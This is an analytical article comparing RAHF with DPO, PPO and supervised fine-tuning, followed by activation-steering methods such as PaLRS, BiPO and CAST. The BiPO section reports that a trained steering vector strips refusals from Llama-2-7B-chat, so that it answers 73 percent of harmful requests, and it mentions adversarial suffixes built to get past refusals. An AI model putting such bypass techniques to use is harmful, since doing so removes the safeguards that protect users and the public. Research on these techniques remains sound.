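Suppose hidden states have just two numbers and RAHF-Dual processes the word "blue" in a response to the sky prompt. At one target layer, the good model's hidden state is (1.2, 0.4), the bad model's is (1.0, 0.2), and the original model's is (1, 0).

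1. The difference vector is (1.2, 0.4) − (1.0, 0.2) = (0.2, 0.2).
2. With $\alpha = 5$, the target is (1, 0) + 5 × (0.2, 0.2) = (2, 1).
3. The model starts at (1, 0), a distance of 1.41 from the target.
4. After some training, the adapted model reaches (1.8, 0.9). The remaining difference is (−0.2, −0.1), and the loss is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.01} = 0.22$.

Liu and colleagues call this loss the mean squared error, but their formula is an unsquared distance. In the example, the mean squared error would be 0.025. Both measures are smallest at the target, but the pull of a squared error weakens as the model approaches it, while that of an unsquared distance stays equally strong.

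In the example, the good model's hidden state has moved by (0.2, 0.4) from the original, and preferred-SFT would keep all of that movement. The bad model's hidden state has also moved, by (0, 0.2). This shared shift might come from something unrelated to preference, such as a format common to both sets of responses. The subtraction removes it, so only the difference between the two models goes into the target. The target then lies well beyond the good model's hidden state, so RAHF-Dual does not simply copy the good model into an adapter.

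The adapter will rarely reach a target exactly, because each token in each text has its own difference vector and one small set of weights has to fit them all. The adapter can fit shifts that recur across many texts much better than shifts peculiar to one text.

Liu and Wang trained a released adapter for Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. They note that they superposed the extracted representations onto the base model, Mistral-7B. This agrees with the formula, in which the difference vectors correct a model that is not part of the first stage.

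The paper doesn't specify which instruction $p$ stands for in the adapter's loss. It could be the preferred instruction, the dispreferred one or no instruction at all. LoRRA uses a neutral text here, and Liu and colleagues say they draw on LoRRA for this step. They use the preferred instruction to visualise hidden states, but they may have used something else in training.

The choice of $p$ could affect the result. If $p$ is the preferred instruction, the base hidden states already contain the effect of a request for good behaviour, and the adapter learns to add a further shift. A user's prompt without the instruction then differs from the prompts used to train the adapter. The adapter might still work, since adapters often transfer between similar prompts, but anyone who reimplements RAHF has to choose $p$ and would do well to test both versions.

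### Settings, and the reasons for them

| Setting for the final adapter | RAHF-SCIT | RAHF-Dual |
|---|---|---|
| Target layers | 10 to 20, in steps of 2 | 10 to 20, in steps of 2 |
| Steering strength $\alpha$ | 5 | 5 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 8 |
| Training steps | 500 | 2,500 |
| Examples per step | 16 | 8 |
| Learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Response tokens used | Up to 512 | First 64 |

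Under these settings, SCIT's adapter processes 8,000 examples and RAHF-Dual's processes 20,000, both far more than LoRRA's did for truthfulness. The adapters have a "LoRA alpha" of 16, a constant that scales the adapter's output and is unrelated to the steering strength.

The target layers and the steering strength come from Zou and colleagues. Liu and colleagues write the layers as "(10, 20, 2)", which probably excludes layer 20, since the layers Zou and colleagues used stopped at 18. They argue that a small steering strength changes the model too little, while a large one disrupts its original hidden states and damages its ability to generate text.

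They chose the middle layers because, in their view, early layers do not yet capture the meaning of the whole input and the last layers are too specialised for particular tasks. They checked this by moving the target layers and measuring win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with reference responses:

| Target layers | RAHF-SCIT win rate (%) | RAHF-Dual win rate (%) |
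|---|---|---|
| 2 to 12 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
| 10 to 20 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| 20 to 30 | 76.3 | 26.9 |

The middle layers work best for both variants, but using the late layers hurts RAHF-Dual much more than the other variant. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. Differences between hidden states grow with depth, so the same $\alpha$ produces a larger disturbance near the top of the network. RAHF-Dual also takes its hidden states from two models, and the differences between them on the same text, which are the second part of the split above, add to the disturbance. The experiment does not separate these two causes, but lowering $\alpha$ at the late layers would be a simple way to do so.

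The 64-token limit applies only to RAHF-Dual. According to Liu and colleagues, the instruction loses influence as the response goes on, and performance fell when they trained on later tokens. They do not explain why SCIT can use up to 512 tokens. Plausibly, SCIT's difference vector shrinks towards zero as the instruction loses influence, so later tokens have targets close to the original hidden states and do little harm. In RAHF-Dual, the difference between the two models remains after the instruction's effect has faded, and $\alpha$ multiplies it by five. SCIT's first stage also trains the model to make its predictions depend on the instruction throughout a response, which may make the instruction's influence last longer.

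### The argument about noisy labels

Liu and colleagues designed RAHF partly to handle errors in preference data. They argue that methods without a reward model, including DPO and HIR, are vulnerable to these errors because they train the language model directly on the labelled responses. If dull or very short responses appear repeatedly in the data, the model may learn to write that way. Removing those responses also removes information about people's preferences. RLHF is less exposed, in their account, because the preference data affects the language model only through the reward model. RAHF is meant to offer similar protection without a reward model.

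The fine-tuned models from the first stage replace the reward model. They learn from the labelled responses, including the errors. The final model processes responses while its adapter is trained, but the loss does not reward it for reproducing them. Its targets are differences between the hidden states of the good and bad models, so features that both models share cancel out. If short responses are equally common among the preferred and dispreferred examples, both models should learn to write short responses, and brevity should mostly disappear from the difference vector.

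A simplified calculation shows what happens to random errors in RAHF-Dual. Assume that fine-tuning shifts a hidden state by the average effect of the training responses, and call this effect $g$ for responses that really are better and $b$ for those that really are worse. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs have their labels swapped, the good model shifts by $(1-\varepsilon)g + \varepsilon b$ and the bad model by $\varepsilon g + (1-\varepsilon)b$. The difference is

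$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)(g - b)$$

Swapping 20 percent of the labels shortens the difference vector to 60 percent of its length without changing its direction, so an $\alpha$ of 5 has the effect that 3 would have on clean data. Real networks are not this linear, but the calculation gives some reason to expect RAHF-Dual to tolerate random errors better than preferred-SFT, whose shift moves towards $b$ with nothing to cancel it.

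The argument is weaker for systematic errors. If annotators regularly choose the longer response regardless of its quality, the good and bad models will differ in response length. The subtraction keeps this difference, and $\alpha$ enlarges it along with everything else in the difference vector.

It is also less clear that RAHF has an advantage over DPO. At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same weight, and swapping a pair's labels reverses its update. Random errors therefore shrink the average update by the same factor, $1 - 2\varepsilon$. DPO becomes more vulnerable later because it gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks against their labels, which increasingly include the mislabelled ones. But SCIT's first stage uses the same logistic comparison and has the same weakness. Any extra protection has to come from the final stage, where a rank-8 adapter trained for a limited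 number of steps has little capacity to memorise individual mistakes. An error that has already changed the difference vectors across many texts would still pass into the adapter.

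## RAHF tested against RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues compared RAHF with four other ways of training on preference pairs: preferred-SFT, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), DPO, and RLHF with PPO. Both variants of RAHF beat all four on AlpacaEval, and human judges preferred their responses to those of DPO, PPO and HIR. However, RAHF's lead over DPO is small and does not appear on every test. PPO scored so poorly on AlpacaEval that its result is weak evidence of what RLHF can do.

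### How the comparison worked

Every method started from the same Llama-2-7B model, already fine-tuned on Anthropic's dialogues, and trained it further on UltraFeedback. Preferred-SFT used only the better response in each pair. Liu and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model because PPO normally begins from an SFT model.

They ran five kinds of test:

- **AlpacaEval** has 805 fairly simple instructions. GPT-4 compares each response with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins.
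- **The Open LLM Leaderboard** combines six benchmarks with known answers: ARC (science questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (commonsense reasoning), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TruthfulQA, and GSM8K (school mathematics).
- **MT-Bench** has 80 harder questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores every answer out of 10.
- **Toxigen** contains harmless sentences and sentences that are harmful in an implicit way. The score is the model's accuracy at telling them apart.
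- **Human evaluation** used six raters, who saw two responses and chose the more helpful, truthful and harmless one or called them similar.

The automatic tests gave these results:

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Six-benchmark average | MT-Bench score | Toxigen accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 54.94 | – | – |
| Preferred-SFT | 73.48 | 55.94 | 4.772 | 49.89 |
| HIR | 61.81 | 55.39 | 4.541 | 43.09 |
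| PPO | 44.69 | 56.22 | 4.784 | 48.62 |
| DPO | 83.68 | 56.50 | 5.678 | 59.26 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.98 | 56.58 | 5.736 | 50.85 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 87.44 | 57.27 | 5.506 | 67.45 |

The highest score in each column belongs to one of the two RAHF variants, but only RAHF-Dual beats DPO on MT-Bench and only RAHF-SCIT beats it on Toxigen. A developer has to choose one variant, so the fair comparison is between DPO and each variant separately.

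The human raters compared RAHF with three of the baselines. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for RAHF:

| Opponent | RAHF-Dual | RAHF-SCIT |
|---|---|---|
| HIR | 74 / 21 / 5 | 79 / 19 / 2 |
| PPO | 88 / 9 / 3 | 88 / 11 / 1 |
| DPO | 35 / 43 / 22 | 41 / 38 / 21 |

The raters did not compare RAHF with preferred-SFT, the strongest baseline on AlpacaEval after DPO.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with three of the methods, keeping the rest of the setup:

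| Test (Mistral-7B) | Preferred-SFT | DPO | RAHF-Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 87.24 | 91.63 | 94.19 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 5.44 | 5.54 | 6.04 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 4.83 | 4.81 | 6.08 |
| MT-Bench, overall | 5.14 | 5.18 | 6.06 |

### What improved

RAHF's clearest gain is over preferred-SFT. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.5 points higher with Llama-2 and 7 points higher with Mistral. Differences that large are very unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. RAHF-Dual's good model is a preferred-SFT model, so this comparison nearly isolates what the bad model, the subtraction and the adapter add. However, RAHF trained its adapter on a part of UltraFeedback that preferred-SFT did not use, so some of the gain may come from extra data.

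The six-benchmark average moved much less. RAHF-SCIT raised it by 2.33 points over the starting model, and about 1.6 of those points came from TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 42.71 to 52.34 percent. DPO followed the same pattern, scoring 50.51 percent on TruthfulQA and changing little elsewhere. Neither method improved the model's knowledge or reasoning much, as one would expect from a short period of preference training. RAHF-Dual effectively tied with DPO, with an average only 0.08 points higher.

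AlpacaEval can also make these models look stronger than they are. The benchmark's documentation, *alpaca eval*, reports win rates of 86.1 percent for ChatGPT and 88.4 percent for Claude against the same reference model. RAHF-SCIT's 87.44 percent falls between them. But RAHF-SCIT scores only 2.05 out of 10 for mathematics and 1.95 for coding on MT-Bench, so a model evidently doesn't need strong general ability to achieve a high win rate on simple instructions against an old model.

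On Toxigen, RAHF-SCIT scored 8 points above DPO, while RAHF-Dual scored 8 points below DPO and only 1 point above preferred-SFT. Liu and colleagues conclude that RAHF did not harm safety. The results don't quite establish this, because the starting model's score is missing and because recognizing a harmful sentence is different from refusing to write one. Preferred-SFT, PPO and RAHF-Dual all scored within two points of 50 percent, which would be close to the score from guessing if the harmful and harmless sentences were equally common.

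Liu and colleagues suggest that SCIT does better than Dual because it takes both sets of hidden states from a single model, which avoids accidental differences between two training runs. This is a reasonable explanation for the six-benchmark average and perhaps the Toxigen result. But the variants are only half a point apart on AlpacaEval, and Dual scored higher on both turns of MT-Bench, so the tests don't establish that one variant is better overall.

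### Does the preference-teaching stage matter?

To test whether RAHF needs its first stage, Liu and colleagues ran LoRRA without it, so that the difference vectors came only from what the model already associated with the two instructions. They also ran a version called LoRRA-Pref, which used the preferred responses for representation learning but left out the contrast with dispreferred ones. On MT-Bench, the scores were as follows:

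| Method | First turn | Second turn | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRRA | 4.350 | 4.463 | 4.407 |
| LoRRA-Pref | 5.450 | 4.988 | 5.219 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 5.925 | 5.088 | 5.506 |
| RAHF-Dual | 6.195 | 5.276 | 5.736 |

LoRRA scored lowest overall of the trained models, below even HIR and preferred-SFT, and it also did worse than RAHF on AlpacaEval. These results support the earlier suspicion that a pair of prompts cannot pick out a clean "preferred" direction in a model with little alignment training.

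The preferred responses alone account for a large part of the improvement, with LoRRA-Pref scoring 0.81 points above LoRRA. Adding the dispreferred responses raised the score by another 0.29 points with SCIT and 0.52 with Dual. Both kinds of response seem to help, though the smaller of these gains could be noise on an 80-question benchmark.

LoRRA-Pref's results are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues describe the method in a single sentence that fits two readings. They may have fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and extracted difference vectors from that model. In that case, LoRRA-Pref's 0.45-point lead over preferred-SFT would suggest that training on hidden states adds something to ordinary imitation of the same responses. Or they may have used the preferred responses only as texts on which to run LoRRA, without a stage that teaches the model preferences. The gain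 over LoRRA would then come from better training texts.

A more direct test would train an adapter to reproduce the hidden states of RAHF-Dual's good model, without subtracting those of a bad model. A second test would keep the subtraction but use two models trained on the same responses with different random seeds. If the adapter in the second test also raised the win rate, the improvement could not be due to preference.

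### The PPO baseline

PPO's win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.69 percent, 29 percentage points below preferred-SFT. Preferred-SFT is one of the simplest methods in the comparison, and PPO used the same preference information through its reward model. The most likely explanation is that this PPO run went badly, perhaps because its reward model was inaccurate or its settings didn't suit the task.

PPO's six-benchmark average is still higher than preferred-SFT's and close to DPO's, and its GSM8K score of 17.51 percent is the best of any method. On MT-Bench it roughly ties with preferred-SFT. The model therefore kept its knowledge but wrote responses that GPT-4 and the human raters disliked, possibly because they were too short. In one printed example, the prompt asked for an executive summary of a company's website. PPO wrote one paragraph of about 60 words, whereas DPO and both RAHF variants wrote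 structured reports of more than 200 words. One example cannot establish a general pattern, but average response lengths would show whether there was one.

The result also conflicts with a claim Liu and colleagues make in favor of RAHF's design. They write that methods without a reward model perform worse than reinforcement learning in their own experiments, which they connect with errors in preference labels. On AlpacaEval, however, all three baselines without a reward model beat PPO, so the published results don't support the idea that a reward model protected PPO from bad data. Their claim may be left over from the paper's first version, which used different data.

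Other researchers have obtained much better results with PPO. In earlier experiments on an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, PPO was the most effective of several training methods and raised the model's win rate against the same reference model, text-davinci-003.

Raheja and Pochhi also point to experiments in which PPO outperformed DPO when the preference data was not diverse. They explain this through coverage, which describes how well the training data represents the responses a policy might give. Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a response under the process that produced the data. Coverage then depends on the average, over the policy's own responses, of

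$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a policy gives a certain kind of answer half the time, but only one in a thousand training responses is of that kind. The ratio for those answers is 500, so the data contains very little information about them. In the theorem that Raheja and Pochhi cite, DPO is guaranteed to converge to the best policy only if the average ratio is bounded for every possible policy. PPO needs this bound only for the best policy, because it samples its own responses.

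The theorem describes what each method can reach when training works, but PPO training often fails. Liu and colleagues say they want an alternative partly because PPO is unstable and sensitive to its settings. Their result may illustrate how hard PPO is to train, which could reasonably matter to a developer with little time for tuning. But it cannot support the broader claim that RAHF outperforms RLHF. RAHF would have to beat a PPO model that was at least better than preferred-SFT to support that claim.

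### How large is the lead over DPO?

DPO is a much stronger baseline, so the comparison with it is more informative. On AlpacaEval, RAHF-SCIT beats DPO by 3.76 points and RAHF-Dual beats it by 3.30.

Whether these differences are larger than chance would produce depends on the number of prompts. For a win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is approximately

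$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 805 prompts, this gives 1.17 points for RAHF-SCIT and 1.30 for DPO. These values agree well with the standard errors in *alpaca eval*, such as 1.2 points for ChatGPT's win rate of 86.1 percent. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.17^2 + 1.30^2} = 1.75$$

RAHF-SCIT's lead is about 2.1 standard errors, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. RAHF-Dual's lead is 1.9 standard errors with Llama-2 and 2.0 with Mistral.

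The calculation probably overstates somewhat the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Both models answered the same 805 instructions, and an instruction that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would remove much of this shared variation and could make the lead look more secure. But the standard error doesn't include differences between training runs. Training DPO again with another random seed or a different $\beta$ might move its score by a point or two. RAHF's win rate also changes a good deal with its steering strength, so the amount of tuning each method received matters for a gap of this size.

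The MT-Bench results with Llama-2 add little further evidence. RAHF-Dual leads by 0.058 points, which is about nine points in total over 160 scored answers. GPT-4 could produce that difference by scoring one answer 10 instead of 1. RAHF-SCIT trails DPO by 0.17 points.

Liu and colleagues describe these results more favorably than their scores justify. They write that RAHF had the highest first-turn score in six of the eight MT-Bench categories and single out reasoning, role-play and STEM as strengths. In the detailed scores, a RAHF variant leads in only four categories: role-play, reasoning, mathematics and humanities. DPO leads in STEM, with 9.1 against 8.7 for the better RAHF variant. Liu and colleagues also say that RAHF beat every baseline on the second turn. RAHF-Dual did, but RAHF-SCIT scored 5.088, below DPO's 5.206.

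The first-turn average printed for preferred-SFT is wrong. It appears as 6.013, which would put preferred-SFT ahead of RAHF-SCIT, but the method's eight category scores average 5.156. The overall score of 4.772 is consistent with the lower figure, so the error seems confined to that one number. The six-benchmark averages printed for PPO and HIR also differ from the averages of their components by about 0.1, too little to change the ranking.

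RAHF-Dual's lead on MT-Bench is much larger with Mistral, at 0.88 points, and most of it comes from the second turn. Moving from Llama-2 to Mistral raised DPO's AlpacaEval win rate by 8 points but lowered its overall MT-Bench score from 5.678 to 5.18, whereas preferred-SFT and RAHF-Dual improved on both tests. Since Liu and colleagues kept the earlier setup, DPO's settings may have suited Mistral less well. The large gap could reflect a weaker DPO baseline as much as a stronger RAHF model.

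The human judgments favor RAHF a little more clearly. They are especially useful because GPT-4 both rated the responses in UltraFeedback and judged AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so the automatic results partly measure how well each method learned GPT-4's preferences. Raters preferred RAHF-SCIT to DPO in 41 percent of comparisons and DPO in 21 percent. If these percentages come from 100 comparisons, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2 percent of the time. For RAHF-Dual, with 35 wins and 22 losses, the figure is about 11 percent. Both results would be stronger if there were more comparisons. Ties were common, at 38 percent for RAHF-SCIT and 43 percent for RAHF-Dual, which suggests that the responses were often hard to distinguish.

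### Unequal data

RAHF trained on text that DPO did not use. Liu and colleagues used one part of UltraFeedback to train the preference models, including PPO's reward model, and another part to train PPO's policy and RAHF's adapter. They trained the DPO baseline only on the first part.

How unfair this was depends on what the experiment is supposed to show. RAHF's adapter loss uses prompts and responses from the second part but has no term for which response was better. RLHF can also use prompts without preference labels, and a method that benefits from unlabeled text has an advantage when labels are expensive. For a developer who has labels for both parts, as Liu and colleagues did, the sensible alternative would be to train with DPO on all of them, and the experiment doesn't show whether RAHF would still win. The extra text could easily affect a lead of three or four points, particularly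 since the adapter learns to process responses to prompts that the first stage never included.

### Response length

Liu and colleagues report neither the average response length nor a length-adjusted win rate. This is a significant gap because the judge in AlpacaEval tends to reward length. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns that GPT-4 may favor longer outputs. Raheja and Pochhi treat length hacking, in which training makes responses longer without making them better, as a general problem for preference methods.

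The effect of response length on scores can be larger than RAHF's lead over DPO. Snorkel AI submitted a model to AlpacaEval and noticed that its reward model and the benchmark both favored long responses. Adjusting for length lowered the model's score from 34.9 to 30.0. The drop was on a later version of the leaderboard, so it does not apply directly to RAHF's results. AlpacaEval has since made length-controlled win rates its default, and these agree better with the ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses.

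RAHF could plausibly make responses longer. Its preferred instruction is to give specific and interesting responses, and its difference vectors would preserve any link between length and preference in UltraFeedback. DPO could also learn to produce longer responses from the same pairs, so RAHF's lead over DPO would shrink under length control only if its responses were longer than DPO's.

Human raters and GPT-4 may well reward a longer, more confident response if they don't check its claims, and the printed examples include false ones. Liu and colleagues present RAHF's two company summaries as more comprehensive than the others, but the models' answers contradict one another about what the company does. RAHF-Dual describes a lottery business founded in 2016 with headquarters in Malta, while PPO describes a marketing agency that Michael Lotts founded in 2015, so at least some of these details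 must be invented. Liu and colleagues also praise RAHF's tables of the planets as accurate, but RAHF-Dual's table gives Mercury a mass of about 302.6 million kilograms. RAHF-SCIT's table gives the correct figure of $3.30 \times 10^{23}$ kilograms.

### Reproduction and later tests

Liu et al. published their code and asked a colleague unfamiliar with the method to install and run it. They report almost identical results. This is more than many machine-learning papers offer, and it makes it less likely that the results came from a coding accident or an irreproducible training run. But because the colleague used the same code, the check could not show whether a poorly tuned PPO baseline, the unequal data or response length affected the results.

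Liu and Wang also released a Mistral adapter that others can examine, and the GitHub record *Add Mistral-7B+RAHF-DUAL+LoRA to AlpacaEval* documents the addition of a RAHF-Dual model to the leaderboard. Neither the adapter nor the leaderboard entry is a replication of the comparison with DPO and PPO.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of that comparison, and RAHF does not seem to have become a common baseline in later work on preference training. All the evidence comes from models with about 7 billion parameters, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A useful replication would train DPO on both parts of the data, tune PPO until it beat preferred-SFT, and repeat each run with several random seeds. It would also report length-controlled win rates, which could be calculated from the existing responses without new training.

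## Steering from preference pairs with the weights frozen

RAHF fine-tunes one or two models to get its difference vectors, then trains an adapter to reproduce them. Several other methods use no adapter and instead change the model's hidden states while it runs, keeping its weights frozen. PaLRS and BiPO add a single steering vector at one layer, CAST edits the outputs of a few attention heads, and RE-Control computes a new edit for every token. All four derive their edits from preference data. Researchers have compared each of them with DPO, but rarely under the same conditions.

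### PaLRS: subtracting two averages

*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) describes PaLRS, a method that involves no training. It runs a model on the responses from 100 preference pairs, averages the hidden states for the preferred and dispreferred responses separately, and subtracts one average from the other.

Liu and colleagues avoided subtracting one response from another because the tokens of the two responses do not line up. PaLRS avoids this problem by using hidden states only at the template tokens that a chat format places after a message, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. These tokens are the same after every text, and the model has processed the whole response by the time it reaches them. La Cava and Tagarelli leave out the question, so the model processes each response on its own.

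Let $\mu^{(+)}_{i,\ell}$ be the average hidden state for the preferred responses at template position $i$ and layer $\ell$, and $\mu^{(-)}_{i,\ell}$ the average for the dispreferred ones. Each position and layer gives one candidate vector:

$$r_{i,\ell} = \mu^{(+)}_{i,\ell} - \mu^{(-)}_{i,\ell}$$

La Cava and Tagarelli consider layers between 30 and 90 percent of the way through the network. They pick the candidate that has the largest dot product with the average preferred hidden state at its layer, then rescale it to the length of that average. While the model runs, they add the rescaled vector $\hat r$ to the hidden states at the chosen layer:

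$$x' = x + \alpha\, \hat r$$

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the averages are (3, 4) for preferred responses and (2, 4) for dispreferred ones. The difference is (1, 0). Rescaling it to the length of the preferred average, which is 5, gives (5, 0). A steering strength of 0.2 then adds (1, 0) to every hidden state at that layer, while a strength of 1 would add a vector as long as the preferred average. The best results came from strengths between 0.2 and 0.8.

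La Cava and Tagarelli made one vector from pairs about mathematics and another from pairs about programming. They tested the first on GSM8K, where the model has to reach the right number, and the second on HumanEval, where its code has to pass a set of tests. The scores are the share of problems solved:

| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, PaLRS | HumanEval, unsteered | HumanEval, PaLRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
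| Llama 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Llama 8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The PaLRS paper also reports results for each model trained with DPO and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. On GSM8K, PaLRS tied with SimPO on Llama 1B and beat both methods on the other models, by 13 percent on Llama 3B, 10 percent on Llama 8B, 29 percent on Mistral and 2 percent on OLMo. On HumanEval, SimPO did at least as well as DPO, and PaLRS tied with SimPO on Llama 8B and beat it by 9 to 28 percent on the other models.

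These are relative differences, and they imply that the trained baselines were weak. If PaLRS scored 0.53 on GSM8K with Mistral and this was 29 percent better than the baselines, they scored about 0.41, which is below the unmodified model's 0.45. On Llama 3B the same calculation gives 0.62, the same as the unmodified model's score. The DPO settings suggest that training had barely begun to change the model. The largest run made a single pass over 10,000 pairs with 256 pairs per update, or about 39 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 20. The run with 100 pairs had about ten updates.

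The comparison also favors PaLRS because La Cava and Tagarelli report its best result from a grid search over random seeds, template positions, layers and steering strengths, but only the best of three data sizes for DPO and SimPO. They describe no separate set of problems for choosing the settings, and they used shortened benchmarks whose scores can differ from the full versions by up to 2 percent on average. The gains over the unsteered models are mostly much larger than that, so the vectors very probably help, but the exact scores are likely too high.

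Neither benchmark measures what people prefer, since nobody compared two responses and chose the better one. One of the printed examples shows how a benchmark score can differ from a reader's judgment. A dentist drills 4 of James's 30 teeth and caps 7 more than he drills, so he fixes 4 + 11 = 15 teeth, or 50 percent. The steered Llama 1B instead subtracts 4 and then 11 from 30, which gives the number of teeth left unfixed. That number is also 15, so the model still answers 50 percent. GSM8K would count this as correct because it checks only the final number, but an annotator who read the reasoning might well reject it.

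It is also unclear what the mathematics vector represents. The model processes each response without its question, so it often cannot tell whether the response is right. The vector may partly capture the style of a good solution, such as writing out each step. Steering toward that style could still help a small model that makes mistakes when it skips steps.

Steering towards one skill sometimes made a model worse at another. With Llama 3B, the mathematics vector lowered the HumanEval score from 0.60 to 0.56 and the HellaSwag score from 0.78 to 0.73. The larger models' scores on general benchmarks changed little.

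### BiPO: training the vector

The average difference between hidden states may not be the most effective vector for changing the output. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, give an example from an earlier method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). CAA appends one answer letter or the other to multiple-choice questions and averages the difference between the hidden states at that letter. One question asks whether to keep a discovery of buried gold secret. Cao and colleagues appended the letter for keeping it secret, added CAA's "wealth-seeking" vector, and let Llama-2-7B-chat continue. The model recommended honesty, so its hidden state at the letter evidently did not reliably indicate what it would write next.

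Their own method, BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization), trains the vector on complete responses. Let $\pi_v(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a response when the vector $v$ is added at one layer, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ the probability without it. BiPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BiPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta \log \frac{\pi_{dv}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - d\beta \log \frac{\pi_{dv}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

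where $d$ is 1 or −1, chosen at random for each batch. When $d = 1$, this is the DPO loss with the steered model as the policy and the unsteered model as the reference. The only numbers that change in training are those in $v$. When $d = -1$, BiPO subtracts the vector and swaps the roles of the two responses, so that the reversed vector should make the dispreferred response more likely.

Suppose that, for the sky pair with $\beta = 0.1$, adding $v$ raises the plain answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the technical answer's by 1. The difference is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554, as in the earlier DPO example. Suppose also that subtracting $v$ lowers the plain answer's log-probability by only 0.5 and leaves the technical answer's unchanged. The difference is then 0.05 and the loss is 0.668, close to the 0.693 of a vector that does nothing. Training therefore pushes $v$ towards a direction that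 works both when added and when subtracted, so a user can turn the behaviour up or down with one vector.

Cao and colleagues tested BiPO mainly on Llama-2-7B-chat, steering at layer 15. GPT-4 rated how strongly each response showed a behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the power-seeking vector raised the average rating from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 1.20. A hallucination vector raised the rating for made-up content from 1.37 to 2.64.

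BiPO differed most from the averaging methods on harmful requests. The unsteered model answered none of them. Adding a BiPO vector made it answer 73 percent, while with vectors from CAA and a similar averaging method it still answered none. Cao and colleagues then added adversarial suffixes to the requests, which are strings of text optimised to get past the model's refusals. Without steering, the model answered 16 percent of these requests. Subtracting the same BiPO vector reduced this to zero, compared with 3 percent for the better of the averaged vectors.

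Steering did little damage to general knowledge. The model scored between 45.4 and 46.0 percent on MMLU with four persona vectors added or subtracted, compared with 45.9 percent without steering. This test did not include the vector that removes refusals. The persona vectors also worked on two other models fine-tuned from Llama 2, one of them for Chinese.

A general preference for better responses is much broader than power-seeking or refusal, so it is less likely to correspond to a single direction. Cao and colleagues also compared BiPO only with other steering vectors. Later experiments with CAST include a comparison with DPO.

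### CAST: small changes at a few attention heads

Causal Activation State Transition (CAST) is a method that Zhang, Guo and colleagues published in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* in September 2026. It is unrelated to Conditional Activation Steering, an earlier method with the same abbreviation.

In a transformer, the attention step of each layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head $i$ computes a small vector $h_{p,i}$ for the token at position $p$, and a fixed matrix $P_i$ converts that vector into an update to the residual stream. CAST changes the small vector before the conversion:

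$$\tilde h_{p,i} = h_{p,i} + \alpha\, m_p\, g_i(h_{p,i})$$

The model then adds $P_i \tilde h_{p,i}$ to the residual stream where it would have added $P_i h_{p,i}$. Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The mask $m_p$ is 1 at positions where the edit applies and 0 elsewhere. The function $g_i$ is the learned part and takes one of two forms:

- a constant vector $v_i$, which is the same for every input;
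- a low-rank map $B_i A_i h_{p,i} / \sqrt{k_i}$, which depends on what the head has computed. The matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ are small, and $k_i$ is the rank.

Zhang and colleagues choose the heads by switching off components one at a time and measuring how the model's preference between two responses changes. Most of their tests use eight heads. They train $g_i$ with a DPO-style logistic loss, using the unedited model as the reference. For summaries, they replace DPO's sum of token log-probabilities with the average per token, so that a longer response doesn't automatically get a lower score.

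The main comparison covers two tasks. In ConFiQA, the model should answer from a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, such as one that names Kering as the owner of the football club Arsenal. In the table below, "included" is the percentage of outputs that contain the passage's answer anywhere, and "exact" is the percentage that consist of that answer alone. In the summary task, the model summarises Reddit posts, and a language model compares each summary with one written by a person. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that the model's summary won. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and LION is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. LoReFT, another baseline, learns edits within a small subspace of a frozen model's hidden states.

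| Test | SFT (starting model) | DPO | BiPO | LoReFT | CAST, every position | CAST, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, included | 59.42 | 88.92 | 81.98 | 82.96 | 81.93 | 82.52 |
| Llama-3-8B, exact | 3.71 | 43.99 | 70.80 | 52.05 | 0.00 | 64.65 |
| Qwen2-7B, included | 39.26 | 79.30 | 84.91 | 89.94 | 82.96 | 66.75 |
| Qwen2-7B, exact | 0.15 | 3.86 | 75.15 | 77.25 | 16.31 | 24.95 |
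| GPT-J, summaries | 44.43 | 62.11 | 51.86 | 47.07 | 61.72 | 52.83 |
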